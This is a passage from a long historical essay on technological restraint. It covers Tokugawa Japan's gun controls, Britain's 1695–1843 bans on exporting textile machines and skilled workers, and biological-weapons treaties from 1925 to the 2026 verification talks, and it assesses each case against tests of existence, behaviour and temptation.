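Protesters and lords both had reasons not to use guns against each other. Protesters were usually bargaining with their lord, not trying to overthrow him, and they could expect to survive if they did not use their guns. A lord who fired on his own villagers risked losing his legitimacy with them. He also risked punishment, because by the mid-eighteenth century the shogunate generally prohibited lords from shooting at villagers who had not used guns themselves. Galindo García adds that a lord could hide a manageable riot from the authorities in Edo, but not a small war.

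Villages did much of the everyday work of controlling guns. The domain nominally owned villagers' guns and kept a register of them, and villagers had to tell it when they repaired or replaced one. But the village decided who could use each gun. In one case that Enomoto describes, a man asked to keep his gun for another year, but the village judged him selfish and gave it to someone it trusted more. In another, villagers sealed up a gun that nobody needed any longer.

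The evidence that people seldom shot each other is good but incomplete. A magistrate's record from Edo in the later seventeenth century covers 300 deaths and injuries, and blades seem to have caused 250 of them. But the shogunate guarded the roads into Edo against smuggled guns, so the city may not have been typical. Rural protests are stronger evidence, because the protesters had access to guns, yet the rising of 1637 was one of the few in which both sides shot to kill.

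The system weakened in the nineteenth century. More people lost their land, some of them joined gangs, and unregistered guns spread. Between 1805 and 1839 the shogunate repeatedly forbade villagers to learn martial arts, including marksmanship. But when its inspectors found hidden guns, they usually registered them and did not punish the owners. From the 1840s villagers around Edo increasingly treated guns as weapons. Some villages used them to drive out gangs, and local authorities rewarded the villages.

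### Rearmament

Foreign rivals ended the long period without new designs. After Britain defeated China in the Opium War of 1839 to 1842, Japanese instructors introduced Western drill for ranks of musketeers. In 1853, an American squadron under Commodore Perry arrived to demand that Japan open its ports. Two years later, the shogunate planned to make 10,000 Dutch-type muskets. According to Hoya, gunnery teachers under contract had produced 8,000 by 1861.

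When the shogunate needed guns, Japan's gun industry could make 8,000 muskets of a foreign design within about six years, so it had kept a good deal of its skill. Perrin's defenders can still point to signs that guns had been forgotten. Following research that Astroth cites, lupusyonderboy describes the industry as having withered by then. John Rodgers, an American naval officer, visited Tanegashima, the island where the Portuguese guns had first come ashore, in 1855 and wrote that its people "seemed scarcely to know the use of firearms". But Rodgers was describing one small island, and as a passing visitor he might not have seen the guns that people there did have.

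The muskets were out of date almost as soon as the smiths had made them, because Western armies were adopting the rifle, whose grooved barrel spins the bullet and makes it fly straighter. In a test Hoya reproduces, twenty men firing at a large target from 400 yards hit it with 4.5 per cent of their shots from smooth-barrelled muskets and 52.5 per cent from rifles. In 1865 the Satsuma domain held a contest at 200 yards. Its matchlock experts mostly missed a metal target three feet square, and their few hits barely marked it. An eleven-year-old boy with an American rifle then hit the target with every shot, and each bullet went halfway into the metal.

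Satsuma bought about 6,600 guns through Nagasaki in 1867 and 1868. The shogunate had been replacing its mixed force of gunners, archers and spearmen with rifle troops before it fell at the end of 1867. The civil war that followed was part of what Howell (2023), in *Technology, Military Reform, and Warfare in the Tokugawa-Meiji Transition*, calls Japan's first large-scale conflict in two centuries. Gunpowder weapons replaced traditional arms only in these years. The late date gives Perrin some support, since Japanese armies had kept using bows and spears long after European soldiers had dropped them.

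Enomoto traces Japan's strict modern gun laws to the American-led occupation after the Second World War, whereas some writers credit Hideyoshi and the Tokugawa. By March 1946 the authorities had confiscated 384,212 hunting rifles and nearly 900,000 Japanese swords. The Japanese government had at first resisted the occupiers' demands, but an ordinance banning most civilian guns followed that June.

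### The verdict

Perrin's version of the case fails the existence test because neither Hideyoshi nor the Tokugawa decided that Japan should give up guns. Two narrower restraints did exist, and they score differently.

The shogunate's control of gun-making passes the test of existence and partly passes the test of behaviour. If the higher figure for Sakai around 1700 is right, the city's output fell by about four-fifths from its level in the 1660s, but smiths elsewhere made up some of the difference. The shogunate faced little temptation because it had no enemy to fight. The lords faced more, and the lord of Sendai gave in to it. The controls caused part of the fall in output, but peace probably did more than the controls to keep the matchlock unchanged. Some form of control lasted from 1607 until the 1850s, but it was tightest for only about eighty years, from the 1660s to the 1740s. The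 shogunate rearmed once a foreign threat gave it a strong reason to.

The limit on shooting people is a better example of restraint. It was partly law and partly custom, it changed behaviour, and it held for about two centuries even though villagers had guns and grievances. Fear of punishment, functioning courts and the interests of both sides helped to sustain it. But it restrained only one use of guns, which remained common throughout the countryside, so it doesn't support Perrin's claim that a whole society can give up a weapon it has mastered.

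## British bans on exporting machines and skilled workers, 1695 to 1843

For almost 150 years Britain tried to stop its machines, and the workers who understood them, from going abroad. Parliament made it a crime to export the machines or to smash them at home. These export laws don't count as technological restraint, because Britain kept using the technology it refused to share. They aimed to deny that technology to rivals who badly wanted it, so their failure would be weak evidence that a country cannot hold itself back. But they are useful evidence on how quickly a rival can copy what another country already has, which matters to any country thinking of holding back alone.

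### What Parliament banned

The historian David Jeremy counts ten major laws on the subject between 1695 and 1799 (*British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, 1973). The first, in 1695, banned the export of William Lee's stocking frame.

The Act of 1718 was meant to keep skilled workers in Britain. According to a summary in The London Gazette, the government's official newspaper, anyone who enticed a worker in wool, metal or clockmaking to go abroad faced a fine of up to £100 and three months in prison. A worker who was practising his trade in a foreign country and did not come home within six months of an official warning forfeited his property in Britain, his right to inherit and his status as a subject.

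In 1749 Parliament raised the penalty for enticing skilled workers abroad to £500 and a year in prison per worker, doubled both for a second offence, and extended the rule to every branch of manufacturing. The same Act banned the export of tools for making woollens and silk, with a fine of £200. A ship's captain who knowingly took such tools on board was fined £100. A customs officer who let them through was fined the same amount and lost his job. An officer who seized tools kept half of what they sold for.

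Later Acts extended the bans as British industry changed. Parliament added tools for cotton and linen in 1774, and textile machines and their parts, models and plans in 1781. The Act of 1782 covered both the workers and the equipment of calico printing, which is the printing of patterns on cotton cloth. Acts of 1785 and 1786 dealt with iron and steel tools and with equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather, and an Act of 1799 made it an offence to entice coal miners abroad. Parliament made one exception to reduce unemployment. It let people export cards, the cheap wire brushes that workers used to straighten fibres before spinning.

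### How people got round the laws

The government printed the same warning about these laws for at least forty years. The London Gazette carried it in August 1773, December 1810 and December 1814. Each time it began with the complaint that several skilled workers had gone abroad "contrary to the Laws of these Kingdoms".

The Board of Trade, the committee responsible for commerce, did much to coordinate enforcement. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) concludes from the Board's records that the policy grew more contradictory and harder to enforce, despite the ingenuity of the officials who ran it.

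Workers were the hardest to stop because officials couldn't see a man's trade and he could lie about it. Samuel Mearbeck, a cutler, wrote to his mother from Boston in 1817 that American customs officers had asked how he got out of England with his tools without swearing a false oath. He answered with a line of verse to the effect that an oath belongs to whoever imposes it, not to whoever takes it for convenience. Jeremy found few documented cases of such perjury, but successful lies would usually have left no record.

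Witnesses told a parliamentary committee in 1824 that French manufacturers or their agents visited English workshops, probably at mealtimes or closing time, and offered workers high wages. Once in France, recruits found it hard to leave because contracts, debts and a passport system tied them to their employers. Some employers sent workers back to England to fetch the latest machines and recruit others.

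Machines were bulkier, but exporters could take them apart. Cookson's doctoral thesis, *The West Yorkshire Textile Engineering Industry, 1780-1850* (1994), describes smugglers mixing the parts of one machine with other goods, or shipping whole machines from ports where nobody was likely to recognise them. Travellers hid plans and models in their hand luggage. Exporters could buy insurance against discovery, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post that summarises Jeremy's 1977 article and was prompted by American controls on chip exports to China. The post adds that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports, and that British diplomats abroad could not reliably identify offenders. One exception was an energetic consul in Philadelphia, who once carried his reports to a British ship himself so that American merchants could not intercept them.

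Despite the ban on exporting plans, foreigners could also learn a good deal about cotton and woollen machinery from a London journal, the *Repertory of Arts*, which printed patent specifications for it from 1794. Jeremy lists these specifications in an appendix to *Transatlantic industrial revolution*.

### The mule that nobody could assemble

Getting hold of a machine was often not enough. In 1783 Joseph Hague of Philadelphia acquired several machines for spinning and for carding (straightening fibres). The Massachusetts Historical Society's *Papers of John Adams, volume 20* suggests that someone had smuggled them out of Liverpool. The machines included a spinning mule, which Samuel Crompton had invented in Lancashire only four years earlier and could spin very fine yarn.

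Hague had emigrated from Liverpool in 1774 and had soon built Philadelphia's first known spinning jenny, an earlier and simpler machine than the mule. But he failed to assemble the mule, and in 1787 the machines went back to England.

Hague gave a different account in a May 1790 letter to John Adams, then vice-president. He wrote that he had left the machines with someone in Philadelphia, and that people working for the British had got hold of them and sent them back to Britain. He did not mention any trouble with assembly, but he was asking Adams to help him get a patent, so he had a reason to leave it out. Both accounts could be true, since machines that had sat useless for four years would have been easy to buy.

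Pennsylvania soon copied the British policy. Members of a local society for promoting manufactures, who had been trying to obtain British machines, petitioned the state to forbid the export of machines and discourage trained workmen from leaving. The legislature passed a two-year Act in March 1788. It exempted cards, as Parliament had done, because Philadelphia made them for the whole continent.

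### Slater's emigration

Samuel Slater took his knowledge of textile machinery to America without bringing a machine. He had worked in Derbyshire with Richard Arkwright's water frame, which stretches cotton between pairs of rollers and twists it into yarn in one continuous operation. Housman's *Slater Mill and Rhode Island System* reports that one unskilled worker could use it to spin 96 threads at once. Slater decided to leave after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania was rewarding people who built such machinery.

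Slater gave his trade as farm labourer and sailed on 13 September 1789. According to American Heritage's *technology transfer*, he did not tell even his mother until he posted her a letter a few hours before boarding. In New York he heard that Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, had spinning equipment that would not work, and he wrote to offer his services. Brown replied that "we are destitute of a person acquainted with water-frame spinning" and offered him all the profits after interest and depreciation. Slater's machines produced their first yarn on 20 December 1790, about a year after his first letter to Brown.

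*The Making of a Hero*, a study of the episode, disputes both parts of the popular story, that Slater rebuilt Arkwright's machinery alone and that he did it from memory. Gail Fowler Mohanty, who teaches at the Rhode Island School of Design, notes that he used machinists from the Wilkinson workshop in Pawtucket. He also had Brown's faulty equipment to examine. His contribution was knowing what a working frame should look like and how it should run, which nobody else in the partnership knew.

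*Tacit knowledge* is skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully pass on in writing or drawings. The Americans also lacked knowledge that a good drawing could have supplied. In 1790, for example, William Pollard of Philadelphia applied for a patent on a frame based on Arkwright's. Jeremy notes that it seems to have had only two pairs of rollers where Arkwright's had four, which would have seriously limited how far it could stretch the cotton. But a drawing can't show how a thread feels when the tension is right, or which small adjustment will stop it from breaking. An experienced operator knows these things but may find them hard to explain.

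British manufacturers had the same trouble with new machines, although no law hindered them. Edmund Cartwright, who patented a power loom in 1785, hired some of Manchester's most skilled machine-makers to improve it, and they "despaired of ever making it answer the purpose". According to Cookson, worsted manufacturers took forty years to apply the idea effectively to their own cloth. Makers often sent skilled fitters with a machine, and exporters to Norway later supplied British managers and operatives as well. Even modern weaving mills employ almost as many people to adjust the looms as to weave on them, because vibration quickly puts them out of adjustment.

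### The inquiry of 1824

In 1824 a parliamentary committee under Joseph Hume, a campaigner for free trade, asked British engineers and manufacturers how easily foreigners could copy their machines. London engineers led by Henry Maudslay thought the French needed only the drawings in encyclopaedias. Manufacturers from Manchester, Glasgow and Norfolk strongly disagreed. They thought even a model was inadequate and only a full-size "pattern machine" would allow a perfect copy. William Fairbairn, a Manchester millwright, reported that the French had obtained English machines but had "failed in setting them to work".

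Jeremy suggests that the witnesses were generalising from their own workshops. Maudslay had pioneered precision tools for cutting metal, which let a good engineer work from a drawing. Makers around Manchester still did more by hand, so individual skill mattered more. Few London engineers had built much textile machinery, and Maudslay probably overestimated rivals who did not yet have tools like his.

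The witnesses' answers also matched their interests. If drawings were enough to copy a machine, the ban on exporting machines was pointless and engineers should be free to sell abroad. If a copyist needed a full-size machine, the ban was worth keeping, and it protected cotton spinners from foreign competition. One of the Manchester witnesses, John Kennedy, had mainly been a cotton spinner for more than twenty years and made machines only for his own mills. Charles Babbage, the designer of the mechanical calculator, later complained in *On the Exportation of Machinery* that the ban had sacrificed the makers of machinery to its users.

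In 1824 Parliament compromised by letting skilled workers emigrate while keeping its controls on machine exports. If tacit knowledge was the main obstacle to copying, this was an odd choice, because the workers carried that knowledge. A Manchester mechanic could now legally go to France and build a machine there that he could not legally ship from Britain.

### Licences and repeal

From 1825 the Board of Trade could license exports that it judged harmless to British industry. Cookson describes decisions that were hard to reconcile. The Board allowed some classes of machine to be sent to continental Europe but not others, yet in 1825 it let Alexander Galloway, a London engineer acting as an agent, send 500 power looms to Egypt. In 1836 it allowed a Turkish minister to take away ten models of cloth-making machinery. Exporters it rejected often applied again, hoping that the rules had changed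 or that the Board would be careless.

Machine-makers did not press hard for repeal in 1824, because British orders kept them busy. A slump in 1825 and 1826 gave them a reason to want foreign customers, and by 1841 they were telling another parliamentary inquiry how much business they were losing because of the law. William Jenkinson described a Mexican order for cotton machinery, worth £70,000 to £80,000, that had gone to Belgium because of the ban. The order would have employed 1,000 people for six months. Thomas Marsden of Salford had avoided the ban by building £30,000 worth of flax machinery in France, where more than £16,000 of the money went on wages. Peter Fairbairn, a leading Leeds maker, said that foreigners "get all our inventions whether we will or not".

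Some Lancashire machine makers hinted that they would set up a company on the Continent if the law stayed in force. Parliament repealed the remaining controls in 1843.

### How much time the laws bought

The dates of individual machines give a rough idea of the delay.

| Machine | In Britain | Abroad | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning jenny | Patented 1770 | Built in Philadelphia by 1775 | 5 years |
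| Water frame | Patented 1769 | Working in Rhode Island in 1790 | 21 years |
| Power loom | Patented 1785 | Available in Philadelphia by 1814 | 29 years |
| A flax-dressing machine | Unpatented, 1819 | On sale in France within six months | Under 6 months |

The jenny was the easiest to transfer. Pennsylvania was still a British colony in 1774, and the 1718 and 1749 Acts barred workers only from leaving the king's dominions, so Hague emigrated legally. The jenny was also simple, and Christopher Tully, another builder in Philadelphia, was soon making one with several improvements on the British patent.

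The law may account for several of the 21 years of delay for the water frame, but seven is a generous upper limit. The American War of Independence took up eight of the 21. Arkwright also had patents to defend until 1785, and some early cotton mills bound their mechanics to secrecy, which limited the number of people who knew the system well. After the peace of 1783, the Americans needed about seven more years, during which Brown and others were trying to build frames without anyone who understood them. The law was partly responsible for that lack of skill, because it was meant to keep skilled workers in Britain.

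The 29 years for the power loom are even less informative, because for much of that time the loom was not a commercial success in Britain either. New machinery also spread slowly between British towns that were free to trade it. Henry Houldsworth, a Glasgow cotton spinner and machine maker, said that Manchester was three or four years ahead of Glasgow in cotton-spinning technology. A foreign country could easily have lagged that far behind without any export law.

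Machines spread slowly in the United States even after Slater had shown how to run one type. His partnership's 1793 mill had 72 spindles, and Massachusetts had no mill on Arkwright's system until 1801, according to Belper Research's *Samuel Slater the Industrialist*. Rhode Island had 167 textile mills by 1815, but a trade embargo and the War of 1812 had kept out much of the competing British cloth. The mule took longer to catch on. Jeremy could identify the type of 5,728 of the roughly 28,000 spindles around Philadelphia in 1820, and only 820 of those were on mules, although American mills could get mules by then. Jeremy attributes the timing of American adoption to markets and technical constraints as well as to official efforts to help or hinder it.

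The evidence for France and Belgium is mostly individual cases. Cookson finds that technology crossed the Channel "without apparent hindrance" even when Britain and France were at war. By 1819 the delay had become short, as the flax-dressing machine shows. Once a country had its own mechanics who understood one generation of machines, they could copy the next from a drawing or a sample.

French tariffs attracted some British technology. Hundreds of lacemakers from the East Midlands moved to northern France after 1815, mainly to Calais, where they could sell to French customers without paying duty or smugglers' fees. They kept buying machinery from home and played a decisive part in boosting industry on the Continent (Bensimon 2019, *The emigration of British lacemakers to continental Europe (1816–1860s)*).

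French and Belgian machines still cost more than British ones and were not as good, so access to British inventions had not closed the gap. If the law had been holding back much trade, exports should have risen a good deal after repeal. British exports of machinery other than steam engines to France, Belgium, Holland and the north German ports nearly doubled from about £252,000 in 1851 to £498,000 in 1853, but they fell to £362,000 the next year, and there are no comparable figures from before 1843. Norway's first significant imports of British textile machines date from the mid-1840s, which looks like an effect of repeal. Cookson gives more weight to falling sales at home, which forced makers to look for customers abroad. Both probably contributed, since makers who wanted foreign orders could now fill them openly.

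### Denial on the five tests

The laws pass the existence test, since the statutes survive and officials tried to enforce them. They only partly pass the behaviour test. Workers had to travel under false descriptions and machines had to be shipped in pieces, which must have deterred some people, but both kept leaving. Foreigners had strong reasons to break the laws, as Brown's offer to Slater shows, while British machine-makers had little reason to do so until home orders declined in the 1820s. Missing skills, war and weak markets did much more than the laws to hold back foreign industry, though the laws probably delayed the water frame abroad by a few more years. The ban on workers lasted 106 years and the controls on machines 148, but enforcement of the machine controls was breaking down in the 1830s, when Britain's own manufacturers had most to gain from breaking them.

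## Biological weapons from the Geneva Protocol to 2026

In 1969 the United States gave up its biological weapons while other countries remained free to keep theirs. This is the clearest case in the debate of a great power renouncing a weapon it had already built. A treaty banning such weapons everywhere followed in 1972, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme into the largest in history. Even so, nobody has shown that any state used biological weapons on a large scale after 1945.

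### The Geneva Protocol and its limits

Governments first agreed to restrict biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of June 1925. The diplomats had met to discuss the arms trade and ended up renewing an older ban on poison gas. At Poland's suggestion, they extended the ban to "bacteriological methods of warfare", which hardly anyone had yet tried to develop.

The Protocol banned only the use of these weapons in war, so a state could still research, make and store them. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and many others also reserved the right to ignore it against an enemy that broke it first or had never joined. In practice it was a promise not to use the weapons first, and nobody was assigned to check that states kept it. The United States signed in 1925 but did not ratify until 1975.

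France and the Soviet Union started programmes in the 1920s, and Britain, Canada and the United States followed around the time of the Second World War. Japan, which had signed the Protocol without ratifying it, spread disease in Chinese cities from 1940. Estimates of the death toll vary enormously. The historian Sheldon Harris wrote in *Factories of Death* (1994) that a 1942 campaign in Zhejiang province also infected thousands of Japan's own soldiers.

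The European powers did not use biological weapons on each other in the Second World War, but this is weak evidence that the Protocol restrained them, because few had one ready to use.

### Why Nixon gave up the American programme

President Richard Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would renounce "any form of deadly biological weapons". In February 1970 he extended the renunciation to toxins, poisons made by living things. Over the next three years the country destroyed its whole stockpile but continued defensive research, according to *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the programme.

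*President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2009), by Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan, is the fullest study of the decision and traces it to a policy review that the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, requested early in 1969. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to keep an offensive option, but Laird and Nixon's scientific advisers wanted to end the programme.

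The case against biological weapons was partly military. They acted slowly, depended on the weather and could spread beyond their intended targets, so commanders could not rely on them in battle. They also added little to deterrence, because the United States could already answer any attack with nuclear weapons. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that "we'll nuke 'em" if anyone used germs on Americans.

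Saving money was at most a minor motive, since the programme took up a tiny share of the defence budget. A greater concern was that states too poor to build nuclear weapons might one day be able to afford biological weapons, and American research was showing them what was possible. A nuclear power therefore had an interest in keeping the whole field undeveloped. This supports Bill Joy's view that the United States gave up its biological weapons because others could copy them too easily.

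Public pressure is harder to assess. In March 1968 some 6,000 sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah, and in July 1969 a chemical leak on Okinawa injured American soldiers. Foreign governments were also criticising the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. But all these controversies were about chemicals, and Nixon kept the country's chemical weapons, promising only that it would not be the first to use lethal or incapacitating ones. Public anger helps to explain why he reviewed the policy in 1969, but not why he gave up biological weapons and kept chemical ones, unless he saw giving up biological weapons as the easier concession.

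The United States had some reason to keep its biological weapons, but not a strong one. The review in Issues in Science and Technology describes an offensive programme that "had finally reached fruition after 25 years of effort" when Nixon ended it. The weapons had evidently become a real option, and the Joint Chiefs thought it worth keeping. But a weapon can work in trials and still be of little use in a war, particularly to a country with thousands of nuclear warheads. Britain had dropped its own offensive programme in the 1950s, soon after it acquired nuclear weapons and well before any treaty required it to.

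### The Convention and the Soviet programme

Nixon's decision made it much easier to agree on a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It had 186 members by the end of 2024, according to the U.S. State Department's annual report on arms control compliance (2025).

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. They must also destroy any they already hold or convert them to peaceful use. Because the ban depends largely on purpose, the same culture of bacteria can be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant. The Convention left the explicit ban on use to the Geneva Protocol, but its members agreed in 1996 that the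 Convention covers use as well.

The Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States accepted the lack of inspections partly because it had already disarmed and so gave up nothing by signing. Officials who thought the weapons had little military value also saw little danger in a rival keeping some.

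The Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme since the 1920s, and soon after signing the Convention its leaders approved a major expansion that drew on the new science of genetic engineering. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, uses documents and interviews with former staff to describe a network of military institutes alongside Biopreparat, an agency that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business. By the late 1980s the programme employed about 60,000 people. The state relied less on large stockpiles than on factories that could start production if war threatened.

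One motive was a belief that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed Nixon's announcement was a trick. An inspection system might have changed their minds, though officials who wanted the money and prestige of a large programme had reasons to keep believing that the Americans were cheating.

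In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg). The Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat, while the American government suspected an accident at a military laboratory. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised Nixon's officials to give up biological weapons, at first found the Soviet explanation plausible. He could check it only after the Soviet Union collapsed. His team identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died, and worked out where they had been in the days before they fell ill. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site on one day, and animals had died in villages further along the same line. These results, which the team published in *Science* in 1994, are very hard to reconcile with the Soviet explanation.

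In 1984 the United States formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Convention, but it learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin confirmed in April 1992 that the programme had existed and ordered it to end. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to allow visits to each other's sites. The visits stopped in the mid-1990s without giving the Western governments access to Russia's military laboratories.

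The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but kept a weapons programme for nearly twenty years, as if it had never joined. But there is no sign that the United States lost anything by disarming alone. The Soviet programme won no war or diplomatic concession that anyone has identified, since the Soviet Union could hardly threaten others with weapons it had to deny having.

Other governments cheated on a smaller scale. South Africa joined the Convention in 1975 and in the 1980s ran a secret programme, Project Coast, that seems to have been aimed mostly at assassinating opponents. Iraq had signed the Convention but not ratified it when it began its main weapons programme in the mid-1980s. It had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents by the Gulf War of 1991 but did not use them.

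### Why the verification talks failed in 2001

After the Soviet revelations, members of the Convention tried to add the inspections it lacked. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol under which states would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to some of them and open suspicious sites to investigation.

On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat but would expose American defensive research and companies' trade secrets. In December the American delegation proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the review conference adjourned without a result.

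Other countries had also obstructed the talks. Some developing countries, including Iran, wanted the protocol to loosen the export controls that kept biological equipment from them, and Western governments refused. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article on lessons from arms control for AI, lists commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls among the disputes that made the protocol fail. He adds that the technology made the politics harder, because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon, and the building around it may hold valuable secrets unrelated to weapons. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, blame "major powers" in general for blocking the protocol. That fairly describes the long negotiation, but the American refusal ended it.

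The Iraqi case gives some support to Mahley's claim that inspectors would miss a determined cheat. After 1991, UN inspectors there had powers that no country would grant in a voluntary treaty, yet Iraq denied having had an offensive programme until July 1995. It admitted filling weapons only that August, after the man who had run its weapons programmes defected. But the inspectors' evidence of unexplained purchases had forced the July admission before he defected. Iraq also had to deceive inspectors for four years, which was much harder than giving false answers on a form.

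The American government had its own reasons for avoiding visits. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the government had been running secret defensive projects, including one to build and test a model of a Soviet germ bomblet. The government considered the work legal, but an inspector from another country might well have disagreed.

Members of the Convention still have only a yearly exchange of information, which began in 1987. Just over 110 members, about three in five, took part in 2024, and nobody checks what they submit. This lack of checks is common in arms control. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements concluded between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight of any kind.

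### Accusations and talks in 2025 and 2026

The State Department's report of April 2025, which covers 2024, accuses two members, Russia and North Korea, of running offensive programmes in violation of the Convention. It describes Russia's programme as the Soviet one "absorbed, not dismantled", and cites renovation at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad that once worked on viruses as weapons. North Korea, a member since 1987, last took part in the information exchange in 1990, when it reported that it had nothing to declare.

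The report is less definite about China and Iran. It says China had a programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s and has never shown that it dismantled the programme. The department is also concerned about Chinese military research on toxins. It believes Iran still intends to do offensive research but concedes that it struggles to tell Iran's permitted work from forbidden work, which is difficult because the ban depends on the work's purpose.

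These are one government's conclusions, and the public version includes little of the evidence behind them. The accusation against Russia is at least consistent, since Arms Control Today (2005) reported the department as already saying that Russia "continues to maintain" an offensive programme. Russia's refusal to open its military laboratories makes the charge more credible, though it could be hiding other things there. But American accusations have sometimes been wrong, most notoriously about Iraq before the 2003 invasion. The 2005 article also describes a dispute over whether the intelligence supported an American official's claims about Cuba.

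Russia makes accusations of its own. In June 2026 its Defence Ministry said that newly declassified American documents supported its claim that US-funded laboratories in Ukraine had done military work, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). The ministry said the documents included a map of laboratories that studied the germs that cause several deadly diseases. Public health laboratories routinely study such germs, as the Convention allows, so the map would not be evidence of a weapon. In November 2022 Russia had asked the Security Council to investigate similar claims, but only Russia and China voted in favour. No investigation that both sides would accept has taken place.

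In 2022, members of the Convention returned to the subject of verification by setting up a working group with sixty negotiating days spread over four years. Its seven topics include compliance and verification, according to *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), which CBW Events published before the August 2025 session. Richard Guthrie, a specialist who has followed the Convention's meetings since 2006, runs this reporting service.

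In February 2026 delegates raised the share of agreed text in the group's draft report from roughly 60 to 75 per cent, but they still disagreed on whether every verification measure had to be legally binding (CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026)). By the end of the August session the share had reached 93.5 per cent, including text that delegates had agreed only informally. The remaining disputes included the question of when a country may refuse to export biological materials and equipment, an issue that the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) called deeply contested. Export controls had also divided negotiators in 2001.

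The talks are further from success than the percentages suggest. Agreement on each paragraph lapses unless delegates agree on the whole report, which any one country can block. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) identifies Iran and Russia as the two countries that had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned the "legally-binding" wording in August. The draft would set up one body to advise on science and another to promote cooperation, but it would not create inspections. Its text on verification deals with what later discussions might cover.

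The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who chaired the conference that created the group, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding" (CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026)). The group began its last five days of talks in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and is due to report to a review conference in 2027.

### Why states have so rarely used them

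Many people feared that biological weapons would become widespread, and Guthrie credits the Convention with "a major part" in preventing this. That is possible, but there are at least four explanations for why states have so rarely used them. Leaders may show restraint because they regard deliberate disease as immoral or fear retaliation. They may also see little military value in it or be unable to make it work, and neither of those counts as restraint.

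Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists, makes the best case for the last explanation. She argues that developing these weapons takes tacit knowledge, as Samuel Slater's work did, in addition to materials and published science. Teams build up this knowledge over years and lose it when managers break them up or stop their members from talking to each other. Secrecy makes this worse, because a government hiding its programme has to divide up its scientists and limit what each of them knows, so they learn less from each other's mistakes.

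If she is right, the Convention may have helped even where states broke it, because it gave them a reason to hide their programmes. But the Soviet Union overcame the barriers by spending heavily for decades. Her argument explains delay, waste and the failure of small programmes better than it explains why a state with working weapons would not use them.

Two cases help to separate the explanations. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had no moral objection to mass killing and no territory that anyone could retaliate against. It tried several times in the early 1990s to spread disease and failed, then killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Lack of skill is the obvious explanation for the failures. The 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five Americans, fit this explanation too, since the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefense laboratory.

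Iraq's restraint in 1991 looks more like fear of retaliation. Its government had used chemical weapons freely against Iran and its own Kurdish population, so moral objections are unlikely to have stopped it. Before the war, US Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq of severe consequences if it used chemical or biological weapons. Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, later told the head of the UN inspectors that his government had understood this as a nuclear threat. Aziz may have been presenting a military weakness as a decision, since Iraq's biological weapons were new and crude. Still, Japan's attacks on China in the 1940s also suggest that fear of retaliation matters, because China could not respond in kind.

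The Vietnam War may be the best candidate for a case in which a moral norm prevented the use of biological weapons. The United States had such weapons and its enemy did not, and it was willing to use tear gas and herbicides. But disease would have been a poor weapon in a country full of American and allied troops, and North Vietnam had nuclear-armed backers.

The most useful evidence would be records of what leaders said when they considered using a working biological weapon. If they rejected it as an atrocity even when their generals thought it would succeed and the enemy could not retaliate, that would suggest the norm restrained them. Soviet war plans would help to show whether the military valued the weapons it had paid for, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas could find out little about how it planned to use them, and the archives that might show this remain closed.

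Technology may provide another test of these explanations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the December meeting in Geneva that AI and biotechnology are making it easier to get the means to develop these weapons (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). If lack of skill has been the main obstacle, attacks should become more common as skill matters less, even if treaties and nuclear arsenals stay the same. If attacks stay rare, the other explanations will look stronger.

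### Development, stockpiling and use

The bans score differently depending on what they were supposed to prevent.

| Test | Development | Stockpiling | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Passes: Nixon in 1969, the Convention in 1972 | Passes, by the same decisions | Passes: the Protocol of 1925, with large exceptions |
| Behaviour | Mixed: the United States stopped, the Soviet Union expanded | Mixed: the United States destroyed its stocks, the Soviet Union kept factories ready | Passes since 1945 |
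| Temptation | Modest for the United States, apparently strong for the Soviet Union | Modest for nuclear powers | Usually low, higher for a state losing a war |
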